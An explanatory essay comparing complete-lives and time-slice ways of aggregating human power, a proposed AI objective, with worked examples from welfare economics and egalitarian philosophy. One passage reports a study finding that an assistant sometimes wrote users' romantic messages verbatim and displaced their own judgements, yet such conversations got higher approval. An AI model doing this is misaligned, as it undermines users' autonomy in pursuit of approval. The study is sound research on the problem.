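# Comparing human power over whole lives or moment by moment

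## What is added up when human power is measured over time

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a person's power is their ability to bring about whatever they might turn out to want. Some researchers propose AI systems whose objective is to preserve or increase this ability. Such a system has to choose between actions that affect many people over many years, so it needs a rule that combines everyone's power at every moment into one judgement. The rule can combine each person's power over time and then compare the people, which is the complete-lives order, or it can compare the people at each moment and then combine the moments, which is the time-slice order. The two orders sometimes rank the same pair of futures in opposite ways. Economists face the same choice when they measure poverty, as do philosophers when they ask whether equality concerns whole lives or particular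 times.

### Power as a range of attainable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define individual power precisely. They use "goal" to mean a condition of the world that someone might want, such as living in another town, even if nobody wants it now. For each goal on a list of possible goals, the AI system estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, and lowers that figure for goals that would take longer to reach. The estimate relies on a model of how people act and make mistakes, and of what everyone else, including the AI system, is likely to do. Individual power then measures how wide a range of possible goals the person could attain from their present situation.

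Power is measured in bits. Someone who can guarantee any one of k outcomes has log₂(k) bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes. A woman with two firm job offers and nothing else to decide has 1 bit. With four offers she has 2 bits, and with sixteen she has 4. If the same thing will happen whatever she does, she has 0.

Heitzig and Potham raise the probability of reaching each outcome to an exponent greater than 1 (they favour 2), add the results and take the logarithm of the sum. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes, so that there are four possible outcomes in all. The person can reach each of them with probability one half. Without squaring, the four halves add up to 2, which is 1 bit, the same as a choice between two certain outcomes. With squaring, the four quarters add up to 1, which is 0 bits. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization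 of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), uses this comparison to explain the preference for reliable control over a gamble.

Power can also be a fraction of a bit because the success probabilities are squared. An applicant who can ask for either of two permits, and receives the requested one 73 times in 100, has about 0.1 bits of power (own calculation: 0.73² + 0.73² ≈ 1.07, and log₂ 1.07 ≈ 0.1). If the office chooses between the permits at random, the applicant's power falls to −1 bit.

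Because the estimate allows for human error, more options do not always mean more power. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any single wrong one. With nine options, they pick the right one with probability 10/18, and the formula gives log₂(9 × 0.56²), or about 1.5 bits. With a hundred options, the probability drops to 10/109 and the result is about −0.25 bits (own calculation).

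Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give a reason to distrust people's reports of their own satisfaction, although asking for them would be simpler. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employed both lead authors at the time. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or take value-laden actions out of the user's hands. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, however, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects had above-baseline approval rates. In one pattern, the assistant wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them, over fifty to a hundred or more exchanges. Some users regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted.

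An AI system guided by people's approval could drift towards more of this. But Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer. They also define disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs and choices are their own, not by how many outcomes the person can reach, so even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation. The finding is evidence against using satisfaction as the measure, but it does not show that attainable goals should replace it.

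A system could instead work out what each person wants and help them get it. Heitzig and Potham reject this approach because people's goals change and behaviour does not fully reveal them. A system that counts possible goals does not have to guess which ones people hold, but it gives every goal on its list equal weight. If the list separates ten flavours of ice cream, the freedom to pick one counts as 3.3 bits, while the freedom to leave the country or stay counts as one bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that the choice of list can distort the measure, and they sketch a version in which every possible state of the world counts as a goal. That version has a similar problem, because its results depend on how finely the system's model divides up the world.

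### Why an AI system might have this objective

The main motive is a worry that people will slowly lose control. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI will gradually outcompete people in work and in making culture. As people become less central to the economy and culture, they become less able to keep either in line with human values. On this account, people can lose power even if no single AI system tries to take it. A system whose objective includes human power has an ongoing incentive not to add to the loss.

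Such a system also has a reason to help, even when it does not know what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham tested this in 2025 with a simulated robot and a simulated human on a small grid. A door that the human could not unlock separated the human from the rest of the grid. The robot had no information about which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because each step let the human reach more squares. This is a proof of concept on a toy problem, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. The experiment also doesn't address whose power matters more, since it had only one human.

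Heitzig and Potham describe using the measure as a limit as well as a target. Under the limit, the AI system assists whoever it works for but may take no action that lowers aggregate human power in the long run. Both uses need a figure that covers many people and many times.

### One table, two ways through it

Measuring human power over time starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each period. Each cell holds that person's power in that period. For example, two people, A and B, might take turns being powerful if an AI system put all its effort at A's disposal for a decade and then at B's.

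| Bits of power | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |

In the complete-lives order, a reader first adds up each row, then compares the two lives by their totals for A and B. In the time-slice order, the reader first compares A with B within each column, once for period 1 and once for period 2, then combines the two results.

A person's power today already includes goals they could reach only later, discounted for the wait. Adding up their power over two periods therefore gives something like a tally of how many options they held and for how long, not a count of separate achievements.

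Economists who measure poverty use a table of the same shape. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, put people in the rows and kinds of deprivation, such as poor health and poor education, in the columns. They call the two orders of combining the entries "row-first" and "column-first". The United Nations' Human Poverty Index is column-first because it scores a country on each kind of deprivation and then merges the scores. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *The “Column-First” Approach to the Measurement of Social Well-Being and Deprivation*, attribute the use of column-first measures in applied work to limits of data. A researcher with separate surveys on health and schooling can fill in the columns but cannot tell which sick people are also unschooled. If the columns were periods, yearly surveys that sample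 new people each time would leave the same gap.

If the rule is a plain sum of bits, the order of adding makes no difference. The table above sums to 8 whether one adds by rows or by columns. The order can change the result only when the rule treats some bits as more important than others, and the usual reason for doing so is inequality aversion.

A measure is averse to inequality if it rises when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Say A has 4 bits and B has 1. If 1 bit moves from A to B, they have 3 and 2. The sum is still 5, but an inequality-averse measure rises. Economists call this requirement the Pigou–Dalton principle, and Heitzig and Potham adopt it as an axiom. The requirement is stronger than the bits suggest. Counted as outcomes each person can bring about with certainty, A's options fall from sixteen to eight and B's rise from two to four, so A loses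 eight options and B gains two. Heitzig and Potham deliberately accept strong requirements like this because they are mainly concerned with people who lose power. With the setting they chose in their 2025 paper, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to another person who already has 1 bit or more can offset the loss.

### Four cases under the plainest rules

For two people, the bluntest inequality-averse rule is to look only at whoever has less. With three or more people, transfers among the better off would not affect the result. The complete-lives order adds up each person's bits over time, then takes the smaller total. The time-slice order takes the smaller value in each period, then adds those values. Four cases show how the two orders differ. One is the alternation described above, called turns. In lasting dominance, A has 4 bits and B has 0.1 in both periods. In shared rise and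 fall, both people have 4 bits in period 1 and 0.1 in period 2, as if an AI system had served them both well and then failed. In steady equality, both have 1.5 bits throughout, which is roughly a free choice among three things. The scores are this report's own calculations.

| Case | A's bits | B's bits | Total for A and for B | Complete-lives score | Smaller value in period 1 and in period 2 | Time-slice score |
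|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rise and fall | 4, then 0.1 | 4, then 0.1 | 4.1 and 4.1 | 4.1 | 4 and 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Turns | 4, then 0 | 0, then 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Steady equality | 1.5, then 1.5 | 1.5, then 1.5 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| Lasting dominance | 4, then 4 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under a plain sum, lasting dominance would tie with shared rise and fall at 8.2 bits, ahead of turns at 8 and steady equality at 6. Both inequality-averse rules lower lasting dominance to 0.2. The two rules differ only in where they rank turns. Turns come second when comparing lives, because each person ends up with the same total, and last when comparing moments, because somebody has nothing in each period.

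The time-slice score can never be higher than the complete-lives score. In each period, the smaller value is no greater than what either A or B has, so the sum of the smaller values cannot exceed either person's total. The scores are equal when the same person has no more than the other in every period. They differ when A has less in some periods and B has less in others.

The time-slice rule scores taking turns slightly below lasting dominance only because the example gives the weaker person 0 bits when people take turns and 0.1 bits under lasting dominance. If the weaker person had 0.1 bits in both cases, the time-slice rule would score both 0.2, so it would not distinguish a society in which people swap places from one in which the same person is always at the bottom. The complete-lives rule would score taking turns 4.1 and lasting dominance 0.2.

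Pattanaik and colleagues prove that this problem extends well beyond the rule of the smaller value. They compare a similar pair of cases, one in which a single person has every deprivation and one in which two people have one deprivation each. No column-first procedure can tell these cases apart if it treats people alike whoever they are and its overall figure worsens whenever some column's figure worsens and no other column's improves. A column's figure that treats people alike shows that somebody is deprived but not who, so the second step cannot establish whether it was the same person each time. The proof does not depend on what the columns stand for, so it covers periods as well as health and education.

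Pattanaik and colleagues' conviction that the first case is worse carries over less easily. They find it most compelling when the columns are substitutes, meaning that having more of one thing softens the lack of another, as good nourishment makes an illness easier to bear. It is disputable whether 4 bits of power in one decade soften a decade without any. A working version of the paper, *On procedures for measuring deprivation and living standards of societies* (Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu, 2007), gives another reason to go through the rows first, called "normative individualism": a society's deprivation should derive from its individuals' deprivations. In a table of periods, a defender of the time-slice order can claim this principle too, because every column already consists of individuals. The defender only denies that the individual's whole life is what should be compared.

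Heitzig and Potham note that applied welfare economics, for instance in work on growth and climate change, more often aggregates across people first and then over time, while welfare philosophy more often does the reverse. They use the economists' order in their own objective, mostly for pragmatic reasons, and give the other order as an alternative.

Heitzig and Potham can use the time-slice order without ranking turn-taking low, because they also count a second kind of inequality, between good times and bad, which the rule of the smaller value leaves out. Their 2025 paper compares two futures for two people. In the first, the two people alternate, each having 1 bit of power in one period and 2 bits in the other. In the second, both have 1 bit in the first period and 2 bits in the second. The plain time-slice rule, which adds up the smaller value in each period, scores the first future 1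 + 1 = 2 and the second 1 + 2 = 3 (own calculation). Heitzig and Potham want the AI system to prefer the first future because it spreads power more evenly over time, and they shape their formula accordingly. Even within the time-slice order, then, how turn-taking ranks depends on how strongly the measure penalises a period that is bad for everyone compared with an unequal one.

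## Why lives might be compared as wholes

When A and B take turns, the complete-lives order ranks the outcome highly because each person's good decade offsets their bad one. Most philosophers who write about distributive equality (how much of some good each person should have) reason the same way about money and well-being. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, describes comparing complete lives as the orthodox view. Its supporters accept that two people can be equals in the sense that matters for justice even if one is better off on any given day.

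### Lives as the unit of comparison

*Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) illustrates the standard view with a remark by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) that egalitarian principles govern the "prospective quality" of people's "lives as a whole, from birth to death", not what they receive at a particular time.

In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Nagel argues that egalitarians give priority to whoever has the most urgent needs, so they must first decide what to count. Because the equality they seek is between persons, he counts aspects of a whole life, such as health, work, education and affection, and leaves out momentary wishes and experiences. The worst off are then the people with the worst overall life prospects. Someone having a terrible month is not among them unless the rest of their life goes badly too.

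John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped much of this debate, allowed economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst-off group. He identified that group by its share of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunity, income and wealth, which are useful to people whatever they want from life. Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, points out that Rawls counts a person's share over a lifetime, including any rise or fall in social position. A medical student living on loans is therefore not among the worst off if she can expect a surgeon's career.

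Ronald Dworkin reached a similar position with a test based on envy. In the version Wagland describes in *Social Injustice*, people start with equal purchasing power, and a division of goods passes the test if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle. After a year, a hard-working neighbour may have more than everyone else, and the others may envy the money. Dworkin therefore applies the test to resources over an entire life and includes each person's occupation in the bundle. The others could have had the neighbour's money by working the same hours, and they chose not to.

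In household surveys, low-income families spent more than they earned while high-income families saved, and some readers inferred that the poor were getting poorer and the rich richer. The economist Milton Friedman (1957), in *Consistency of the Permanent Income Hypothesis with Existing Evidence*, replied that many of the low earners were having a bad year and living on savings from better ones. In his view, one year's income identifies the rich and the poor only if it is a good estimate of their expected income over a lifetime, or a large part of one. For example, two farmers might each earn 20,000 and 60,000 in alternate years, with one's good years being the other's bad years. A survey in any single year would find that one earns three times as much as the other, but over two years each earns 80,000.

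Friedman's point is about measurement, and he does not argue that unequal lifetimes are unjust. It also relies on households being able to carry money from one year to the next.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the case for comparing lives in exactly this form, but their reasons fit together as follows:

1. Claims of justice belong to persons.
2. A person lasts a whole life.
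3. Benefits at one time can make up for the same person's losses at another.
4. So inequality at a moment matters only through its effect on lifetime totals.

Critics have attacked each of the premises, and the conclusion also goes further than the premises do.

### Persons have the claims

Egalitarians disagree about whether someone who has used up a fair share can claim more. Suppose two brothers each inherit the same sum at twenty. One trains as an electrician and saves, and the other spends everything. By fifty, the first is comfortable and the second is poor. A government that equalised their positions at every moment would take from the saver to help his brother at fifty, and again at sixty if the brother had spent that too. Wagland regards this as the best reason for egalitarians to compare complete lives. If people could expect a new share at each stage of life, they could squander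 each one, and careful people would repeatedly pay for it.

This defence works only if the lifetime total counts what each brother received. If it counts what each brother enjoyed, the two lives are unequal and the saver still owes the spender something.

The argument from responsibility also covers only the inequalities that people bring on themselves. A man is not responsible for a bad decade that resulted from a government decision. When a referee suggested that unequal periods might reflect people's free choices, Galanis and Veneziani replied that the quantity in their examples could stand for resources beyond anyone's control, in which case the question of equality over time would remain.

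Responsibility also doesn't explain why the period should be a whole life. An observer can't judge whether someone earned a reward without seeing the effort too, so a single moment is too short, but a decade might be long enough. As Cass explains, egalitarians usually choose whole lives partly because it is hard to pick a shorter period without being arbitrary.

The harder case is the brother who is destitute at sixty. Cass draws on Paul Bou-Habib, who argues that people live autonomously only if they can endorse their plan of life while they are living it. A choice made at twenty does not make a life at sixty autonomous if the older person rejects the choice and has no decent alternatives. This objection is awkward for people who appeal to responsibility, since that appeal rests largely on the value of autonomy.

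Defenders of the complete-lives view can answer by adding a social minimum, a level below which nobody may fall at any time. Wagland treats this as a separate principle from equality, because it depends on people's needs at the time and does not compare their shares. Defenders can consistently accept both principles, but they then no longer hold that justice as a whole depends only on lifetime totals.

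### A person lasts a whole life

Derek Parfit's work on personal identity raises a different problem. Memory, intention and character connect a person's earlier and later selves, but these links weaken over the decades. An eighty-year-old may barely remember being fifteen and share few of that teenager's aims. If the teenager was miserable, a pleasant old age seems a little like compensating someone else.

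Nagel replies in a footnote that concern for equality does not depend on any theory of how people persist through time. It requires only that two people having one experience each is different from one person having both. A theory of identity then determines "the size of the units" to which a principle of equality applies. This is a good defence of equality, but it gives less support to the complete-lives view. If the right theory of identity implied that a person lasts for less than a whole life, Nagel's principle would apply to those shorter units.

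A person's links to their past and future fade gradually, so there may be no point at which one unit of comparison ends and another begins. *Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel 1997) considers a view that needs no such boundary. It compares people at each time by their lifetime well-being, discounting the parts of life distant from that time. Suppose A has 10 units of well-being in the first half of life and 0 in the second, B has the reverse, and from either half the other half counts for 50 per cent. In the first half, A's discounted sum is 10 and B's is 5, and in the second half the figures swap (own calculation). The two lives have equal totals but are unequal at every time. If the other half counted in full, both sums would always be 10, which is the complete-lives result. If it counted for nothing, only the present half would matter.

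Supporters of the complete-lives view usually answer that politics has to treat people as the same person throughout their lives, whatever the metaphysical truth. Pensions, contracts and criminal records depend on this. The answer is weakest for people with dementia. Daniels asks whether it would be irrational for him to insist that a person with advanced senility is not really him, and to refuse to plan for that person's care. He sets the question aside, although his subject is how much a society should reserve for the old.

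### Later gains can make up for earlier losses

People routinely accept a loss now for a larger benefit later, and usually nobody objects. Rawls accused utilitarians, who seek the greatest total well-being, of extending this reasoning from one person to a whole society. When one person bears the loss and another gets the benefit, nothing compensates the first person.

Nagel concludes that, because compensation is possible within a life, anyone who adopts a principle of equality should apply it between lives and not within them. This possibility does not show that equality is valuable, and an opponent of equality can accept it too.

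Daniels gives the example of Olga, a figure skater who had a grim, narrow childhood devoted to training and later became a star. Her plan may have been imprudent, even though it succeeded. But saying she was unfair to her own childhood seems to him a metaphor. If her parents imposed the plan, they wronged Olga, not an earlier stage of her, by denying her a normal upbringing and the chance to design her own life.

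However, some losses may be impossible to make up. Cass asks readers to score, from 0 to 5, how far a person can live autonomously, where 0 means that the basic conditions for autonomy are missing. One life scores 2 in its first half and 3 in its second. Another scores 5 and then 0. Both add up to 5, but the second person lives autonomously for only half of their life. Cass thinks the extra opportunities in the good half do not adequately compensate for having no autonomy in the other.

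Cass makes the same point about basic liberties. Imagine a society that denies freedom of speech only to the old. The young find it easier to get a hearing, so each person might have as much freedom of speech over a lifetime as if everyone always had it. The policy still looks wrong. Cass acknowledges that it may look wrong for other reasons, including the insult to the old and the loss of their views to everyone else, so the example does not by itself show that the problem is a failure of compensation. Daniels shares part of the worry. He imagines a society in which everyone works for a bare living from twenty to thirty in return for later privileges, and suggests that liberties may be goods that people should not save up in this way.

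A defender of comparing whole lives can reply that a life without autonomy for half its length is a worse life, so the comparison would still reflect the loss. This seems right, but it means that adding up the two halves was the wrong way to value the life.

### Young and old

Age is the clearest practical case for the complete-lives view, because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old. Suppose a health service provides 8 units of life-extending treatment per person in the first half of adult life and 3 in the second. At any given time, the young are allotted 5 more units than the old, but over a full lifetime everyone receives 11. If the service instead gave 8 units to each member of one race and 3 to each member of another, the gap would remain over whole lives, because people do not change race as they grow older.

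Daniels uses this difference to defend some rationing by age. He compares two schemes. In one, nobody over about seventy can have certain expensive treatments, such as dialysis or bypass surgery, and the savings allow the health service to develop all of them for younger patients. The other allocates treatment by medical need, regardless of age. Each treatment then costs more, so the service can develop only one of them, or must ration several by lottery. People have a lower chance of reaching old age under the second scheme.

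Equal lifetime totals cannot settle which scheme is better, since everyone could pass through either. They also would not rule out a much harsher arrangement. Cass repeats the philosopher Dennis McKerlie's example of a city where the old live in miserable, overcrowded homes while the young live in comfort. Each person has comfort when young and misery when old, so their lives are equal overall.

Daniels therefore adds a second step, which *Am I my parents' keeper?* (Daniels 1988) develops into a "lifespan" approach. Once justice between persons has fixed each person's lifetime share, society should divide it among the stages of life as a prudent person would. To keep the choice fair, he imagines people who do not know their own age, health, income or aims. They cannot favour the stage they are in, so they would want a fair chance of the opportunities normal at each stage. Daniels thinks they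 would also prefer a better chance of reaching a normal lifespan to a slightly longer old age, and so would choose the scheme with the age limit, though he is less sure of this than of the rest. He adds that the argument does not justify hospitals or doctors using age limits outside a system that covers people's whole lives.

Prudence may not protect the old as well as Daniels hopes. According to Wagland, Daniels expects prudent people to keep their income roughly equal across the stages of life. McKerlie objects that few people reach ninety-five, so a full share saved for that age would probably be wasted. Declining health also makes it harder to turn money into a good life. For both reasons, a prudent person would leave little for that age, even if a year at ninety-five matters as much as a year at thirty.

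Wagland imagines a doctor refusing Mrs Smith five more months of life because, as a rational twenty-year-old, she would have spent the money on a cultural trip to Italy. The example is an objection to Dworkin, who asks what insurance people would buy if they were looking ahead from youth. It is a weaker objection to Daniels, whose planners do not know how old they are.

The lives are equal only if each generation lives under the same arrangement. Suppose the health service in the example used to give everyone 5.5 units in each half of adult life, then changed to 8 in the first half and 3 in the second just as one generation grew old. That generation receives 5.5 and then 3, or 8.5 in total, while later generations receive 11 (own calculation). Daniels considers a real complaint of this kind, from old people who are refused dialysis, which did not exist when they were young. He answers that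 they had better access to the treatments available in their youth, but admits that the exchange becomes less favourable when technology improves quickly.

### Comparing lives, adding periods and ignoring everything else

The conclusion that inequality at a moment matters only through its effect on lifetime totals combines three claims: egalitarians should compare whole lives, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its periods, and nothing except the lifetime total matters. Nagel's argument about compensation supports comparing whole lives, but it gives no reason to add up their periods.

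Galanis and Veneziani assume separately, for simplicity, that the periods of a life can be added up. They find this natural for income or an index of primary goods, and treat it as a first step for something subjective like utility. An egalitarian could instead judge each whole life by its worst period. In the four cases above, each person's worst period is 0 bits when A and B take turns and 1.5 bits under steady equality. Taking turns would then rank last and steady equality first, even though whole lives are still being compared (own calculation). The high rank of taking turns in the complete-lives order therefore depends on adding up the periods. One reason for departing from a plain sum is the idea that a life of great suffering and great happiness is worse than a more even life with the same total. Kappel suspects that this idea rests on a confusion.

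Someone can also add up each life and still care about other things. On Larry Temkin's strict definition of the complete-life view, an egalitarian should object to one person's being worse off than another "only to the extent" that the person's whole life is worse. Even this definition concerns only equality. Daniels requires normal opportunities at each stage of life as well as fair lifetime shares. Kappel notes that someone could treat relieving severe suffering as a separate goal from lifetime equality, but prefers to replace both with a single principle that gives more weight to benefiting people who are worse off.

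### Well-being over a lifetime

An egalitarian who accepts all three claims and applies them to well-being will sometimes, surprisingly, have reason to favour the person who is better off now. Suppose a man has had fifty hard years and is now comfortable, while a woman has had fifty good years and has just lost her job and her home. If only one of them can receive a benefit, the egalitarian has a reason to give it to the man, because his life as a whole is still worse. The woman may have a stronger claim on other grounds, such as urgent need, but not on the ground that she is worse off than he is today.

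Rawls's list of primary goods includes "powers", so he would have counted these over a lifetime too, although he was thinking more of the authority that comes with offices than of the range of goals a person could attain. The case for adding up periods is strongest for goods like income, which people can save in good years and spend in bad ones. This leaves open whether people can carry over power in the same way.

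## Why distributions might be compared moment by moment

If only lifetime totals matter, an egalitarian cannot object to a society in which one group dominates another, as long as the groups regularly change places. McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, used such a society to argue that egalitarians should also care how people compare at any given time. Davies (2018), in *Health(care) and the Temporal Subject*, describes the example as two groups that swap social standing during their lives, each exploiting and dominating the other in turn. In a passage Cass quotes, the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure gives the example a feudal setting, with two castes that change places every twenty years. Everyone spends equal time in each position over a lifetime, but one caste is always at the mercy of the other.

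### Adding up inequality at each time

To compare the views, suppose A and B each live through two twenty-year periods. A period at the top brings 4 units of well-being and a period at the bottom brings 0. If the castes swap, A has 4 and then 0, while B has 0 and then 4. If they never swap, A has 4 in both periods and B has 0 in both.

McKerlie proposes the simultaneous segments view, which compares different people's lives over the same stretches of calendar time. An egalitarian measures the inequality in each stretch, adds up the results, and prefers the distribution with the smallest sum. When the castes swap, the gap is 4 in each period and the sum is 8. If both people had 2 units throughout, the sum would be 0 (own calculation). McKerlie (2001) explains in *Dimensions of Equality* that inequality counts equally whenever it occurs, so the view gives no special weight to the present.

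The view depends on adding the two gaps together. Since they run in opposite directions, someone could instead say they cancel out, which would bring back the complete-lives result. McKerlie accepts that a person who values equality for its own sake could think this. The choice between adding and cancelling seems to depend on what is bad about inequality. If it is a bad feature of a society at a time, a second unequal period is a second bad thing, but if it is a wrong done to B, a later period in B's favour might make up for it.

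On the simultaneous segments view, the society with fixed castes also scores 8, because the gap is again 4 in each period. Like the column-first measures of poverty that Pattanaik and colleagues studied, the view ignores whether the same people are worse off in each period. Anyone who thinks that the fixed castes are worse needs another principle. Kappel mentions the option of counting both lifetime inequality and inequality at each time as bad. If they have equal weight, the swapping castes score 8 and the fixed castes 16 (own calculation).

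### Which parts of two lives to compare

In *Inequality* (1993), the philosopher Larry Temkin gives an example that doesn't involve domination. One man has health, wealth, a loving family and inner peace. Another is a disfigured, penniless beggar who has lost the people he loved. After forty years their situations reverse, so their lives are equally good overall.

Temkin also considers comparing corresponding segments, the same stages of different people's lives. An egalitarian would compare A's childhood with B's, even if B was born decades later. If A and B are the same age, their corresponding stages are also simultaneous, and the view gives 8 for both the swapping castes and the fixed castes. If their ages differ, corresponding and simultaneous comparisons can give different results. In McKerlie's city, where the young live in comfort and the old in misery, comparing corresponding segments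 reveals no inequality, because everyone has the same youth and the same old age. It also reveals none between the castes if A is born into a ruling caste and B is born into the other caste twenty years later, just as it rises to the top. Both have 4 and then 0, but B dominates A during the twenty years they share.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes matching segments by rank in *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003), comparing the best segment of A's life with the best of B's, the second best with the second best, and so on. When the castes swap, each person's best segment has 4 and each person's worst has 0, so there is no inequality. When the castes never swap, the gap is 4 in both comparisons.

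So far this agrees with comparing complete lives, but the two views give different results when lives have the same total and different shapes. Suppose A has 4 and then 0, while B has 2 in both periods. The totals are equal, but when the periods are matched by rank, A is 2 ahead in the best period and 2 behind in the worst, so the gaps add up to 4. The table gives the sum of the gaps for all four cases (own calculation), where 0 means no inequality.

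| What the egalitarian compares | Castes swap | Castes never swap | Comfortable youth, miserable old age, B a generation younger | A has 4 then 0, B has 2 then 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lives | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Simultaneous segments | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Corresponding segments | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Segments of the same rank | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Lippert-Rasmussen claims that matching by rank fits the intuitions in favour of comparing complete lives and also gains support from intuitions against doing so. The last column shows how it can do both. But matching by rank does not support the intuition that the swapping castes are unjust, since it treats them as perfectly equal.

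McKerlie does not rely on Parfit's doubts about personal identity, though they might seem to support his view. If each stage of a life were like a separate person, egalitarians would have no reason to compare only stages that occur at the same time, and would have to compare all of them. McKerlie finds this implausible and keeps the ordinary idea that one person lives a whole life.

### Priority for people who are badly off now

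Kappel accepts that something is wrong in these societies but denies that it is inequality. He replaces equality with the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians care how far B is behind A, but on the priority view only B's own level matters, so B's claim would be just as strong if A did not exist.

A simple way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of each person's well-being in each period. Going from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the total, while going from 3 to 4 adds only about 0.27. The swapping castes score √4 + √0 + √0 + √4 = 4. Giving everyone 2 units throughout scores about 5.7, so the priority view also favours sharing. The fixed castes also score 4, because they contain the same two good periods and two bad ones (own calculation).

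Raising everybody's level shows how the two principles differ. If a period at the top brings 14 units and a period at the bottom brings 10, enough for a very good life, the gap is still 4 in each period and the simultaneous segments view still gives a total of 8. On the priority view, the inequality now matters very little. Two people with 14 and 10 score 6.90 in a period, and two with 12 each score 6.93. By comparison, two people with 4 and 0 score 2, and two with 2 each score 2.83 (own calculation). Readers whose objection to the castes fades as the lower caste becomes comfortable are probably objecting to misery, as Kappel suggests, rather than to the gap.

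McKerlie came to agree that priority is easier to defend than equality when the unit is a person at a particular time, but he disagrees with Kappel about lifetimes. According to McKerlie, Kappel rejects lifetime priority because in some cases people would help whoever is suffering most now, even if someone else has suffered more over a whole life. McKerlie thinks such cases show only that priority applies at particular times as well. If a doctor can save either a twenty-year-old or a sixty-year-old, the younger patient surely has some special claim. If priority explains that claim, it must be because the younger patient has had less life.

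McKerlie develops this into what he calls the life-stage view in *Justice and the Elderly*, and defends a similar position in a later book, *Justice between the Young and the Old*. Suppose an old woman now has 1 unit of well-being and a young man has 6. The same money would raise her to 2 or him to 8. He would gain twice as much, but if well-being is valued by its square root, her gain counts for 0.41 and his for 0.38 (own calculation). A planner who only wanted a single life to go as well as possible would spend the money on youth. McKerlie thinks the old woman's present state gives a reason to help her, although the young man's larger gain or fairness over lifetimes may outweigh it. Unlike Daniels, he does not always give priority to lifetime fairness.

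Combining the two kinds of priority separates the societies that each-time priority ranks equally. Taking square roots of lifetime totals gives scores of 4 for the swapping castes, 2.8 for the fixed castes and 4 for constant equality. Adding the scores for each period to these gives 8, 6.8 and 9.7 (own calculation). Taking turns is then better than having a permanent underclass but worse than constant equality. That order may be closer to what most people think than the order given by any single principle in the table.

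### Enough at every moment

Davies proposes a threshold in place of priority. On this view, called momentary sufficientarianism, people have much stronger claims to health care whenever their health falls below a certain level, however good the rest of their lives may be.

The argument starts from two patients who both live to eighty. Davies measures their health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and death as 0. Adali has very poor health, 0.2 a year, until a treatment at forty raises her to 0.8. Bilal has perfect health until an accident at forty leaves him at 0.1. Over their lives Adali has 8 + 32 = 40 QALYs and Bilal has 40 + 4 = 44. If a doctor can offer only one of them further treatment at forty, lifetime equality, lifetime priority and a lifetime threshold all favour Adali. None of them gives a reason to choose Bilal, who faces four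 decades of extreme ill health. Davies's argument requires only that there is some reason to choose Bilal, not that he should get the treatment.

Davies chooses a threshold over equality because whether someone needs a doctor does not depend on how healthy other people are. The case against priority is that many medical needs can be met completely. Once a patient's severe pain has gone, so has the claim to pain relief, and any further claim needs a different kind of reason. This argument works less well for goods that people can always use more of. Davies accepts that different goods may call for different principles, and does not object to young people starting out poorer and building up wealth as long as every generation does the same.

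With a threshold of 1 unit, each society always has one caste below the line, whether or not the castes swap. If the lower caste had 1.5 units, both societies would meet the threshold. Davies gives two objections that would still apply. A lifetime principle, which works alongside the threshold, condemns the fixed castes. And for social standing, perhaps only equality is enough, in which case no caste system could meet the threshold. Domination is a separate wrong, which the next section discusses.

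A threshold that applied without exception would also forbid some things that patients want. Cass's example is a painful operation that saves someone's life but pushes them below the threshold for a while. One answer is that the threshold exists to protect people's ability to live autonomously, so a doctor may breach it when necessary to preserve that ability. This answer is sensible, but it depends on considering the patient's life beyond that moment.

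### The length of a segment

McKerlie's view requires a decision about how finely to divide time, and if that decision is arbitrary, so is the verdict about who is worse off. Suppose the castes swap every year. Comparing people one year at a time shows a large gap in every year, while comparing them over two-year stretches shows none. Davies raises the same difficulty about Adali and Bilal. Adali is better off over the second forty years, but she could still be worse off than Bilal in some part of them, and the same problem arises again within each smaller part.

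Bidadanure concludes that a whole life is the least arbitrary unit, and calls it the "par excellence time unit of distributive fairness" (quoted by Davies). Theorists don't choose when a life begins and ends. Together with the reasons in the previous section, this makes the lifetime a natural unit for some questions about fairness, but shorter periods could still matter.

Davies answers that there is one other unit nobody has to pick, the moment. A moment has no parts, so it cannot hide any inequality. People also care about some things moment by moment. Someone in severe pain may worry about how it will affect their life, but mostly they mind how it feels now.

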